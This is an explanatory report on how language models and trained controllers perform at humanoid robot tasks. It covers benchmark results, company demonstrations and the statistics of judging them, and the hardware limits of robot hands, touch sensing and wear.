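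Lu and colleagues trained the model on 2,500 simulated episodes of five basic activities, such as carrying boxes and opening doors. They then ran it on a real G1 without training it on real images. The robot carried a box from one table to another in 13 of 20 trials and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the true success rate for carrying could plausibly be from about 43 to 82 percent. The robot had rubber hands without finger control, which limited the researchers to these two tasks.

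The language model was fairly quick, accounting for only 11.5 of the 61 seconds that a successful carry took on average. Most of the time went on moving the robot and waiting for it to settle before taking a picture, so a carry would still have taken about 49 seconds with an instant model. The model is small by current standards and answered without writing out its reasoning first.

ATLAS gets its movement from video of a person. Software recovers the motion of someone picking up a banana, for example, and adapts it to the G1's proportions, so the language model doesn't have to work out how to bend down. Claude writes a short specification for the new task, which might list a paper ball as the object, a grip that encloses it, and success as the ball being held above the floor. Other software finds the ball and shifts the recorded reach so that the hand ends up there.

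On the real robot, ATLAS picked objects off the floor in 38 of 60 attempts: a can in 16 of 20, a banana in 11 of 20 and an apple in 11 of 20. It lifted boxes in 17 of 20. In all 11 trials in which it had already picked up rubbish, it put the rubbish in a bin. In the 36 floor placements that the researchers could score for retries, the robot lifted the object on the first try in 67 percent and within five tries in all of them. But it couldn't retry after dropping something that breaks, such as a glass.

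GPT-6 Astra has also controlled a real G1 more directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model set arm-joint targets and opened or closed the hands, and separate tests in which it sent walking commands to the manufacturer's controller. It succeeded in two of three trials at picking up and dropping an object, and in all three at turning, approaching and stopping. The tests show that the arrangement can work, but six trials are far too few to estimate how often it would.

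### Programs that run without the model

A language model can also write the robot's program in advance. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with trained policies on household tasks for a simulated G1. All the methods used the same frozen whole-body controller and the same small camera images, so differences in walking skill can't explain the results.

For each task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received a description and a recording of one human demonstration. They could experiment in the simulator for up to 101,000 steps but weren't allowed to train a neural network. Their finished programs then ran on 100 new episodes without calling the language model. The trained policies learned from 60 demonstrations. They included π0.5 and ACT, an older imitation method without a language model.

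| Task | π0.5 | ACT | Astra's programs | Opus's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two targets, one with each hand | 58% | 30% | 89% | 78% |
| Carry a box to the counter | 19% | 61% | 54% | 71% |
| Close the dishwasher | 79% | 93% | 100% | 33% |
| Move a plate between racks | 65% | 60% | 14% | 20% |
| Load cups into the dishwasher | 92% | 56% | 21% | 28% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 75% | 68% | 65% | 61% |

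On average, the programs did nearly as well as ACT, with one demonstration instead of 60. They did best at reaching, where a program can steer each arm separately by locating its target in the camera image. They did much worse with plates and cups. Each model had three development sessions per task, and results varied widely between them. For example, Opus's 33 percent at closing the dishwasher is what one program that always succeeded and two that never did would average.

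Some of the failures came from poor tools. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the researchers gave Astra sharper images, camera calibration and software for calculating joint angles. Its average rose from 53 to 76 percent, and its success at loading cups rose from 32 to 85 percent. The models' difficulty with the dishwasher in AA-Robotics-Sim may therefore be easier to fix than the scores suggest, although the two dishwasher tasks differ.

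To make up for a missing tool, Opus calculated arm positions in 22 of its 27 programs using the G1's dimensions, which it had learned in training from Unitree's published description of the robot. This is a clear example of general training helping with a physical task, but the benefit may have been small, since Astra's programs didn't use dimensions learned this way and its average was four points higher.

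Developing the programs cost $296 for Astra's 27 sessions and $420 for Opus's, or about $11 and $16 per session. Running the programs requires no further model calls, so a factory that repeats one task thousands of times could pay very little in development costs per repetition. Long tasks remain a problem. Even with the better tools, Astra's three programs for stacking three blocks on another table succeeded in 19, 0 and 0 percent of episodes, and ACT never succeeded.

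### Ahead on 13 of 30 tasks

The Galbot team tested GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks from HumanoidBench, an older benchmark with tasks ranging from walking and crawling to opening doors. According to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra beat the best of three reinforcement learning methods on 13 tasks and tied it on one. Astra's average reward was 581.9, compared with 338.2 for the strongest of the three.

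Astra had large advantages, however. Those methods had to learn to control all the robot's joints from scratch, while Astra sent speeds and body positions to controllers that could already make the robot walk. It also received information from the simulator that a real robot would have to measure. Astra was run only twice on each task. A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean the task was completed, and Astra's average passed the benchmark's own success threshold on only six of the 30 tasks. It got through the maze and pushed a box to its target, but never opened the door far enough to pass through. It scored zero on the kitchen task, as did the best of the other methods.

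The door and kitchen tasks are closer to household work than the maze. The Galbot team found that many failures happened between stages, when a change of posture disturbed a contact needed for the next stage. A whole-body controller keeps the robot upright through such a change but doesn't ensure that a hand stays on a door handle.

### Why 98.8 percent on SIMPLE says little about a home

GPT-6 Astra's most striking humanoid result is a 98.8 percent success rate on SIMPLE, the simulated G1 benchmark on which Z-sight scored 81.9 percent. Like much housework, SIMPLE combines walking with handling objects. However, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* was designed to find the most Astra could do under favourable conditions, and three of those conditions would be hard to reproduce in a home.

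First, Astra analyzed successful demonstrations of each task before the test. It kept complete numerical recordings of the movements, along with small programs for finding a useful piece of a recording and adjusting it to the scene. On the four tasks where the researchers tested the effect of this preparation, it raised the success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 percent. The comparison with trained policies is fair in this respect, since they learn from demonstrations too. But no such recordings exist for a task like putting away the dishes in a particular family's kitchen.

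Astra could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps, and the time it spent thinking didn't count. In a simulator, a failed grasp has no consequence except that the robot has to try again. On an arm benchmark that Astra nearly solves, an episode took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly a dollar, so a person waiting for the robot would notice the delay more than the price.

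Finally, ready-made controllers handled the walking and balance. A real robot can have these too, so this condition is less artificial than the other two, but it means the score doesn't measure Astra's ability to control a body.

The SIMPLE benchmark has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good systems. HITCH's small model reached 98.9 percent after training on the basic activities and ten examples of each SIMPLE task. ATLAS succeeded in 87 of 90 episodes on three picking tasks, using one human video for all of them. ACT, which has no language model but used 100 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 82 of 90 on the same three tasks. Lu and colleagues note that most SIMPLE tasks involve the same cracker box, so a policy can learn to use the box's appearance to judge how far away it is.

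Their experiments also show that a SIMPLE score can be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. They trained one version of their model only on SIMPLE examples and tested it on four HumanoidArena tasks, including opening a door and moving a box onto a shelf.

| Training examples | SIMPLE | HumanoidArena (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Ten per SIMPLE task | 95.0% | 18.8% |
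| Five basic activities | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| Both | 98.9% | 28.8% |

The version trained only on SIMPLE scored 95 percent on that benchmark but hardly better than the untrained model on HumanoidArena. Adding the SIMPLE examples to the basic activities made the model worse overall on HumanoidArena. Every SIMPLE example involves picking up an object from a table in front of the robot. The model became better at the similar task of moving a box onto a shelf but worse at different tasks, such as opening a door.

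Success on SIMPLE can also require less than a householder would. In the Galbot team's own run, at the benchmark's hardest setting and with a different controller, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, including eight of the ten in which one hand passes a carton to the other. SIMPLE doesn't require the carton to stay secure after the first hand lets go. When the researchers added that requirement to three scenes in which the handover had worked, Astra passed two.

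*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also includes a prototype test that is closer to home life. People's needs determine the tasks, the model receives no demonstrations, and the simulation keeps running while it computes its next action. In this test, Astra left a refrigerator open, struggled to work out unfamiliar mechanisms and acted on outdated images.

### Which part deserves the credit

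The clearest way to measure how much one part of a system contributes is to replace only that part. Lu and colleagues did this with the body controller, running 240 episodes with each version. They used scripted programs instead of a language model so that bad decisions wouldn't affect the results.

| Body controller | Success of the same scripts |
|---|---|
| HITCH's tracker | 97.9% |
| The same tracker before extra training | 94.2% |
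| SONIC | 27.9% |
| AMO | 12.9% |

SONIC and AMO are also trained controllers, and both are useful for some tasks. AMO, for example, was one of the controllers behind Astra's 98.8 percent on SIMPLE. But a controller has to be good at the particular movements that the layer above it commands. The scripts often lined the robot up with a table by stepping sideways, and SONIC covered only 6 percent of the distance on such steps, so the hands couldn't reach their targets, however good the plan was.

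Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation when they ran ATLAS on six controllers. Success at picking an apple off a support ranged from 18 of 20 attempts to none. Results for opening a cabinet door varied less, from 45 to 60 successes in 60 attempts. The little evidence available suggests that language models almost always fail to control a humanoid without a trained controller. Anthropic concluded in July that models made progress with the humanoid only through higher-level commands, and no later test in this section shows a language model balancing one by itself.

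Changing the language model had a less predictable effect. Ren and colleagues had five models write the ATLAS specifications for seven tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 produced working specifications for all seven, and GPT-6.2 Astra for five. When the robot lifted a box in simulation, it succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with Haiku's specification, 75 percent with Opus's, 60 percent with Astra's and 20 percent with one from Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model. Astra's specification for the cabinet door worked in all 20 attempts, while Opus's worked in 65 percent. A more capable model therefore isn't reliably better at this job, perhaps because naming an object and choosing a grip aren't very demanding.

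In HITCH, training a model to control the robot's body improved results more than using a larger model. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 3.3 percent of SIMPLE episodes before this training and in 51.1 percent after learning the five basic activities, while the much larger Qwen3.8-Max succeeded in 12.2 percent. In a version that couldn't measure the positions of points in the image, success fell to 2.8 percent. The trained model did slightly worse on SIMPLE when it reasoned in writing, mainly because it based careful calculations on wrong measurements without checking them.

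The language model can be removed once somebody has written a program for the task. The scripts behind HITCH's 97.9 percent made no model calls, and neither did the programs in BiGym 2.0. In HumanoidBench's walking task, a script that sent the trained controller a fixed speed earned an average reward of 747, above the success threshold of 700. Astra earned 849, so most of the walking score came from the controller.

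Without the language model, the robot cannot take on a task for which nobody has written a program. The scripts that Lu and colleagues wrote with Claude Opus 5.5 cover only the tasks they were made for, whereas the trained model completed 42.5 percent of HumanoidArena episodes without having practised any of its tasks. A language model can also correct a mistaken description. When Ren and colleagues deliberately told ATLAS to look for a green apple in a simulated scene with a red one, it failed in all 60 attempts. When they let Claude review the camera images and rewrite the description, ATLAS succeeded in 37 of 60.

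On the physical robot, the largest controlled improvement came from a different part of ATLAS, a small network that learned during each session how far the G1's hand tended to miss its target and adjusted the commands to compensate. The adjustment shifted the hand by a few centimetres, and Claude had no part in it. The robot picked up objects from the floor in 38 of 60 attempts with the network and 15 of 60 without any correction, though differences in calibration between sessions may account for some of the gap.

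## Company demonstrations and what their numbers show

Google DeepMind and Figure have filmed humanoids tidying shelves and filling a dishwasher, which are longer and more domestic jobs than the G1s did in those laboratory trials. But a company that demonstrates its own robot chooses the tasks, the room and the footage. When it also publishes success rates, they can be much lower than the videos suggest.

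### How Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two models that work together. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") is a VLM that plans the job and keeps track of it. Gemini Robotics 2 is the VLA that moves the robot. Google's earlier VLAs controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one also makes the robot walk and crouch.

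If someone asks the robot to tidy a room, the reasoning model works out the steps from camera images and passes the current step to the VLA. It then monitors the video until the step is finished, and can trigger another attempt if something goes wrong. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers register the VLA as a "tool", which the reasoning model calls much as a program calls a function. In the version Google DeepMind (2025) released the year before, the calls were instructions in ordinary language. ER 2 can also process the next step while the robot is still moving, so the robot pauses less.

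In one demonstration, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots still need to move faster.

Judging when a step is finished is difficult. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could place a video frame in one of five stages of a task, from 0–20 percent complete to 80–100 percent. It was right 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size doesn't matter when tying a rubbish bag, but a robot that fills a 250-millilitre cup in five seconds would pour nearly 50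 millilitres too much if it stopped 0.96 seconds late.

Hansen and Xu also compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, using a VLA to control a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. ER 2 did better in all three cases, including the last, where poor grasping is less likely to make a good plan fail. The comparison measures the gain from a better language model, but not what the robot could do without one.

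### Unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in

Google DeepMind published charts of Gemini Robotics 2's success rates at the launch. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* report these figures from them:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
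| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo, fixed arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
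| Franka Duo, fixed arms with grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The two bulb tasks are unusually easy to compare because both use the same robot, model and five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. eesel AI points out that unscrewing a bulb is forgiving, whereas to screw one in, the hand must keep the bulb aligned while turning it. Any recent language model can explain how to change a light bulb, so the robot probably doesn't fail to screw one in nearly two times in three for lack of general knowledge.

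All five results with the SharpaWave hands are multiples of four percent, which is what 25 trials per task would produce. If there were 25, the true success rate could be about 20 to 55 percent for screwing in a bulb and about 75 to 98 percent for unscrewing one. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference would be real. Picking something up from the floor is probably also harder than from a table, since about 35 trials of each would make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. Showing the same for the eight-point gap between shelf and table would take about 250 trials of each.

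Google DeepMind reports much better results for grippers than for fingers, and says in its own chart caption that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging." eesel AI concludes from the table that fingers make a robot worse at fine work, but the figures don't fully support this. Nobody tested the grippers on a ziplock bag or the hands on the insertion task, and the Franka arms stand on a fixed base while Apollo has to balance.

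Google DeepMind's marketing is less careful. One Gemini Robotics 2.5 product page gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the "delicate actions" the company's robots can complete. Another, for the VLA itself, says the model released in November "unlocks human-level dexterity".

### What version 2.5 added

That model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on November 10, 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. According to the Chinese technology report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

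| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The company evidently picked the seven tasks with the largest improvements out of the 200. A relative rise of 30 percent takes a robot from 50 percent success to 65, and a rise of 100 percent takes it from 40 to 80, but going from 5 percent to 100 is a rise of 1,900 percent. The improvements are still real, and jobs such as untying a bow involve soft materials that robots have long handled poorly. But an adult folds trousers successfully almost every time, so a 40 percent success rate is hard to reconcile with human-level dexterity.

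The baseline is also puzzling. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32 percent on a dustpan task in July, yet the baseline scored zero on a dustpan task in November. The two tests may have used different dustpans, robots or hands, or the baseline may be another model, so we can't use these scores to measure the rate of progress. The zero may also mean that the older model had no training on the task, in which case much of the gain would come from new demonstrations rather than a better model.

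General-purpose language models contributed to version 2.5 in a different way. 智东西 reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon worked as a simulator, using pictures of a real scene to build a virtual copy and generate thousands of variations for the robot to practise on. It also analysed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested remedies in simulation and on real robots. If this works well, it would ease the shortage of robot data. However, the published results don't separate Argon's contribution from that of the new demonstrations.

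凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) cautions that the release's best-looking safety score, 99.5 percent resistance to dangerous requests disguised as normal ones, belongs to Argon, not the model that moves the robot.

### Figure's Helix

Figure announced Helix, its first model of this kind, in February 2025. Like Google's system, it has a slow part and a fast part. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* puts the slow part, System 2, at about 7 billion parameters and the fast part, System 1, at 80 million. System 2 is a VLM that runs seven to nine times a second. System 1 is a policy that controls the arms, torso, head and fingers 200 times a second.

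The VLM sends the policy a latent vector, a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the request, instead of words. A new vector arrives every 0.11 to 0.14 seconds, and the policy issues 22 to 29 commands before the next one. A vector can carry details that are awkward to put into words, such as exactly where to hold a crumpled bag. But people can't read it to find out what the robot is trying to do, and the policy only works with vectors from a VLM it has trained with. Google's arrangement, in which the reasoning model calls the VLA as a tool, makes it easier to replace either model.

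Figure's *Helix* claims that with language, "new skills can be specified on the fly". The robots in the demonstration picked up household items they had never seen before, which is impressive and fits what web training did for RT-2 and π0.5. But reaching for an object and closing the fingers is a familiar movement even when the object is new, so this result doesn't demonstrate a new skill.

Helix 02, the successor, adds Figure's 1,000 Hz whole-body controller, which extends control to the legs. In its main demonstration, a robot walked across a full-sized kitchen, unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded the machine and started it. Figure says this took four minutes with no resets or human intervention, and believes it was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* counts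 61 actions, or about one every four seconds. When its hands were full, the robot moved drawers and doors with a hip or a foot.

### How to judge a demonstration

To judge a company's demonstration video, a viewer needs to know whether the robot or a person chose the movements, how fast the video plays, how many attempts the company made, whether the robot had practised in that room, and how often somebody helped it.

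The best-known case of people misjudging a robot's autonomy is Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks, played games and chatted, and many people who saw the videos thought the robots were autonomous. Reports over the next few days established that Tesla employees had been assisting them remotely, and one robot said so when a guest asked. The easy conversation looked most like the work of a language model, but it came from people. The robots reportedly did walk using their own software, though walking depends less on language models than anything else they did.

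The event still provided evidence about the robots' hardware. If a person can pour a drink by controlling a robot remotely, then its motors, fingers and cameras are good enough for that task, and better software could in principle do the same. Teleoperation is a reasonable way to test what a robot's hardware can do, as long as the company discloses it.

Playback speed is easier to check. Many companies print it in a corner of the video. If they don't, a viewer can time a dropped object. Anything reasonably heavy takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or 0.11 seconds in a video played at four times normal speed. People walking in the background are a rougher guide.

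The number of attempts matters most and is the hardest thing to see. Suppose a robot does a task ten times without a mistake. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of that is

(1 − f)¹⁰

With f at 26 percent, this comes to 0.05. A robot that fails one time in four would therefore still produce a perfect run of ten about once in every 20 tries, and ten successes can't confidently exclude it. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives:

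| Attempts, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A success rate is hard to use without the number of trials. 凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind has not said how many trials produced the 96 percent success rate in its factory pilot with Mercedes-Benz. Both 24 successes out of 25 and 960 out of 1,000 would give that figure.

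Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At the same success rate, it would complete all 61 actions in Figure's kitchen only 4.4 percent of the time. To complete all 61 in half its attempts, it would need to get each action right 98.9 percent of the time.

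That would be strong evidence of Helix 02's reliability only if the run in the video was one of the first. With 50 attempts, even the robot that succeeds 4.4 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one perfect run. Fifty four-minute runs take less than three and a half hours, so a film crew could get the footage in a day. The calculation is rough, since real errors aren't independent and a robot that fumbles a plate may recover. But it shows that we can learn little about the failure rate from a single video, whatever the company's intentions.

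A policy trained in one kitchen may work there only because things are where they were in training, so a demonstration in that kitchen may not show whether the robot could work in another. A company can address this doubt by filming in a stranger's home, or by letting a visitor move the dishes and choose what to ask the robot to do. A good test changes something that would make memorised movements fail but wouldn't trouble a person.

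A short video can't show how often a person has to intervene. An eight-hour shift contains 120 four-minute runs, so a robot with a 99 percent chance of completing each run will get through the whole shift without a failure on only three days in ten. If each failure requires human help, somebody always has to be nearby. A long unedited recording is much better evidence of how often people intervene than a highlight reel, provided the camera also shows who else is in the room.

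One honest success proves that a task is possible for a robot with that body, sensors and software. Helix 02 got through 61 actions in a kitchen, which no robot could do by luck alone, and showed that a learned policy can carry dishes and keep its balance at the same time. But a single success doesn't show that the robot usually succeeds, or that it would succeed in every kitchen.

### One hundred trials per task

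Some humanoid results involving the same companies include enough trials to estimate reliability. In *CLIFT*, researchers from Berkeley, Google DeepMind and Nvidia tested an on-device version of Gemini Robotics on a real Unitree G1 (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The robot had to put an object in a box, insert a bottle into a cup carrier, and pass a plate from one hand to the other before setting it down. All three tasks took place at a table, but the robot stood on its own legs, and a separate trained controller kept it balanced.

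The team recorded two hours of teleoperation for each task and sent the data to Google, whose service returned a trained policy without giving access to its inner workings. This policy did substantially better than π0.5 trained on the same recordings, but it wasn't reliable enough for real use. The robot then made 100 attempts at each task, and a VLM scored every moment of each attempt for progress, quality and safety. The team had calibrated the VLM against 100 human judgements of which of two attempts was better.

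The software cut each attempt into short pieces and compared each piece with others that began from a similar-looking scene. It labelled the best 30 percent "positive" and the rest "negative", so a good grasp could be labelled "positive" even if the attempt failed, and clumsy movements in successful attempts could be labelled "negative". Google's service trained the model again on all the data with these labels, and the robot then ran the model with the "positive" label only. These labels resemble the quality labels in π0.7.

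After two rounds, the success rate was close to 100 percent on all three tasks. Even a perfect score in 100 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, but a single successful video would be compatible with a much higher one. The researchers note that the robot also developed behaviour not in the demonstrations.

The robot practised and took its tests on the same fixed set of scenes, so its scores measure how well it mastered those scenes, not how well it would handle another bottle or table. It also planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and finished each plan before making a new one, so it could be slow to respond if a plate started to slip.

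Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 the same practice. It also improved, but levelled off well below Gemini. The starting model therefore mattered a great deal, although the two differ in size and design, and the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's advantage comes from better language training or more robot data. Practice on the robot itself, with a VLM as the judge, turned a mediocre policy into a nearly perfect one.

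## Hands, touch, batteries and wear: the limits set by the body

A robot's motors, fingers and sensors limit how much practice and better models can improve it. Teleoperation is a good way to test those limits, because a human supplies the intelligence. If a skilled operator succeeds at a task, as with the drinks at Tesla's event, the hardware is good enough for it. A more capable language model may not help with tasks the operator fails at, but failure is weaker evidence than success because the controls may be at fault. Operators usually see less than they would with their own eyes and often feel nothing.

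### Bare hands and remote control

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people's bare hands with a pair of fixed robot arms on ten tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. The arms had grippers for four of the tasks and five-fingered hands for the other six. Operators controlled the arms either with a virtual-reality (VR) system or by moving a small copy of them, which the real arms followed. Some of the copies had motors that pushed back when the robot met resistance. In the researchers' own version, software also resisted movements that resembled earlier failures.

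| Method | Average times for the ten tasks, added up | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 s | 397 of 400 |
| Copy arms with force feedback and software guidance | 844 s | 394 of 400 |
| Copy arms with force feedback | 990 s | 360 of 400 |
| Copy arms without feedback | 1,090 s | 328 of 400 |
| Virtual reality | 1,465 s | 309 of 400 |

With the best controls, the arms succeeded almost as often as bare hands, so hardware probably doesn't explain why a policy fails to pour water with arms like these. But even with those controls, the robot took six times as long as a person, not counting failed attempts.

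How much speed a humanoid lost depended a good deal on the task. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1 with five-fingered hands on an active building site. Two operators controlled its arms with a headset and its legs with foot pedals. The robot picked up a hand tool, carried it about four metres and put it in a bin in all 20 trials, but took 72 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds by hand. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took 149 seconds instead of 47, and 4 of 20 attempts failed, mostly because the robot didn't get a stable grip on the roller. The motors also overheated in long sessions. These were fairly easy jobs for the robot, since the researchers had chosen tasks within its limits on weight and grip.

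Part of the slowness comes from the controls. On the building site, an operator with VR experience carried the tool in 62 seconds, while a novice needed 83. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. By the fourth attempt, the task still took 111 seconds with the robot and 37 by hand, but practice had been narrowing the gap by about 27 seconds per attempt. The operators were slower with the robot but not clumsier, since the instrument travelled a shorter distance than it did by hand.

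Robots can also move faster than their operators drive them. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes software that learns a natural pace from people moving a handheld gripper, then retimes teleoperated recordings to match that pace before a policy trains on them. A policy built on this method stacked three cups in about 3.5 seconds. An earlier policy, trained on teleoperated demonstrations and then sped up, took 14.7 seconds and succeeded less than half as often.

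Robot hands with many joints are the hardest to control remotely. *DexterityGen* (2025) lists the reasons: the fingers hide the object from view, the operator feels little, and most systems transmit finger positions rather than forces. In a small pilot in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026), operators' grasps were so fragile that small errors often made them fail. But *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) presents a newer interface and says it gives operators human-level dexterity at moving objects within the hand. If so, the controls caused some earlier failures that seemed to show the limits of robot hands.

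In *JOIN* (2026), which tested robot arms for assisting people, an expert controlling the arms was faster than methods that automated part of the job on all four tasks, though with only five trials of each. Better software could clearly have helped there. But a human operator's speed isn't an upper limit. Physical Intelligence let robots practise the most precise part of four jobs, including driving a tiny screw and plugging in a network cable. The robots became up to three times faster at that part, and on some tasks they became faster than human operators.

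Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that intelligence is the bottleneck, and that robots with simple grippers could already be chopping vegetables and cooking if they had the software. Success rates under teleoperation support this for many household tasks, but they don't show that the same hardware could work at a person's pace or keep going all day.

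### Inside a robot hand

A gripper with two parallel fingers needs only one motor. The gripper that Zhou, Li and colleagues used opens to 85 millimetres and squeezes with 10 to 140 newtons. A hand modelled on a person's may have 20 or more degrees of freedom, and the designer has to find room for the motors.

One solution is to put them in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, called tendons. Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, notes that Tesla's Optimus has a hand of this kind with 22 degrees of freedom, because that many motors won't fit inside it. Tendons keep the fingers light, but they have to carry large forces. For a finger that bends at the knuckle,

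tendon pull × pulley radius = fingertip force × finger length

If a cable bends an 80-millimetre finger using a pulley with a radius of 8 millimetres, pressing with 20 newtons at the fingertip takes a pull of 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. Cables under such loads stretch and rub, and a slack cable makes the finger's position uncertain. In 2008 Holson, a roboticist, worked on a robot with a hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other. The hand was very hard to control and its cables were hard to keep tight, so Holson used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks.

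Another option is to put small motors in the hand and add gears. A gear ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's torque by 100, before friction, and divides its speed by 100. It also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by 100², or 10,000. A light touch on the fingertip therefore hardly disturbs the motor, which makes motor current a poor sensor for gentle contact. Some hands use rigid rods instead of cables. *Dexterous Teleoperation of 20-DoF ByteDexter Hand via Human Motion Retargeting* (2025) describes one with 20 degrees of freedom. Its thumb can pinch against the index finger but, unlike a human thumb, can't fully oppose all the other fingers. This limits how well the hand holds soft or irregular objects and how smoothly it can shift its grip from finger to finger. No language model can remove that limit. GPT-6 Astra's failures at turning objects in a simulated hand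 had another cause, though, because a small trained policy did well with the same hand.

Heat restricts every design. A motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. To hold a one-kilogram object between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least

force = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip force needed to hold the object is about 10 newtons. If the object is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the force rises to about 25 newtons and the motor produces roughly six times as much heat. Unless the gears can lock, the motor keeps producing this heat even when the hand is still, and a finger-sized motor has very little surface through which to shed it.

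Robot hands also wear out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has sold thousands of factory robots, says in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has yet made jointed fingers with the strength and lifetime that industrial work needs. By contrast, the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of parallel gripper. A robot that picks something up every ten seconds makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift, or 720,000 in a year of 250 shifts. If a $5,000 hand lasts a million grasps, a year's wear costs $3,600. If it lasts only 100,000, a year's wear costs $36,000, and the robot has to stop for a new hand about every seven weeks.

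Humanoid makers rarely publish the measured lifetimes needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did tell investors in October 2025 that the hand and forearm made up most of the engineering difficulty of Optimus. In Google DeepMind's results, robots with grippers did much better than those with fingers. Better training might close that gap without making the fingers last longer.

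### Adding and removing touch

Robots can sense touch in several ways. In one common design, a small camera inside the fingertip films a soft gel pad as objects press into it. In another, magnetic sensors measure how far a flexible skin has moved at many points. Both designs can show where on the fingertip an object is pressing, which a single force reading can't.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues ran the clearest test with a language model. They had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated arm directly. The five tasks, such as inserting an HDMI plug, depended on contact. The researchers changed only the information the model received and ran 100 trials of each version.

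| Information given to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch readings without camera images | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures of the touch readings | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch pictures and written forces | 48% |

Giving the model touch readings as written numbers more than tripled its success rate. In one attempt with the plug, the model interpreted a rising force as an obstruction, corrected the plug's position and continued once the force had dropped. This is a real contribution from a language model, since nobody had trained it to use this sensor. But it still failed half the time, so detecting contact doesn't guarantee the right response.

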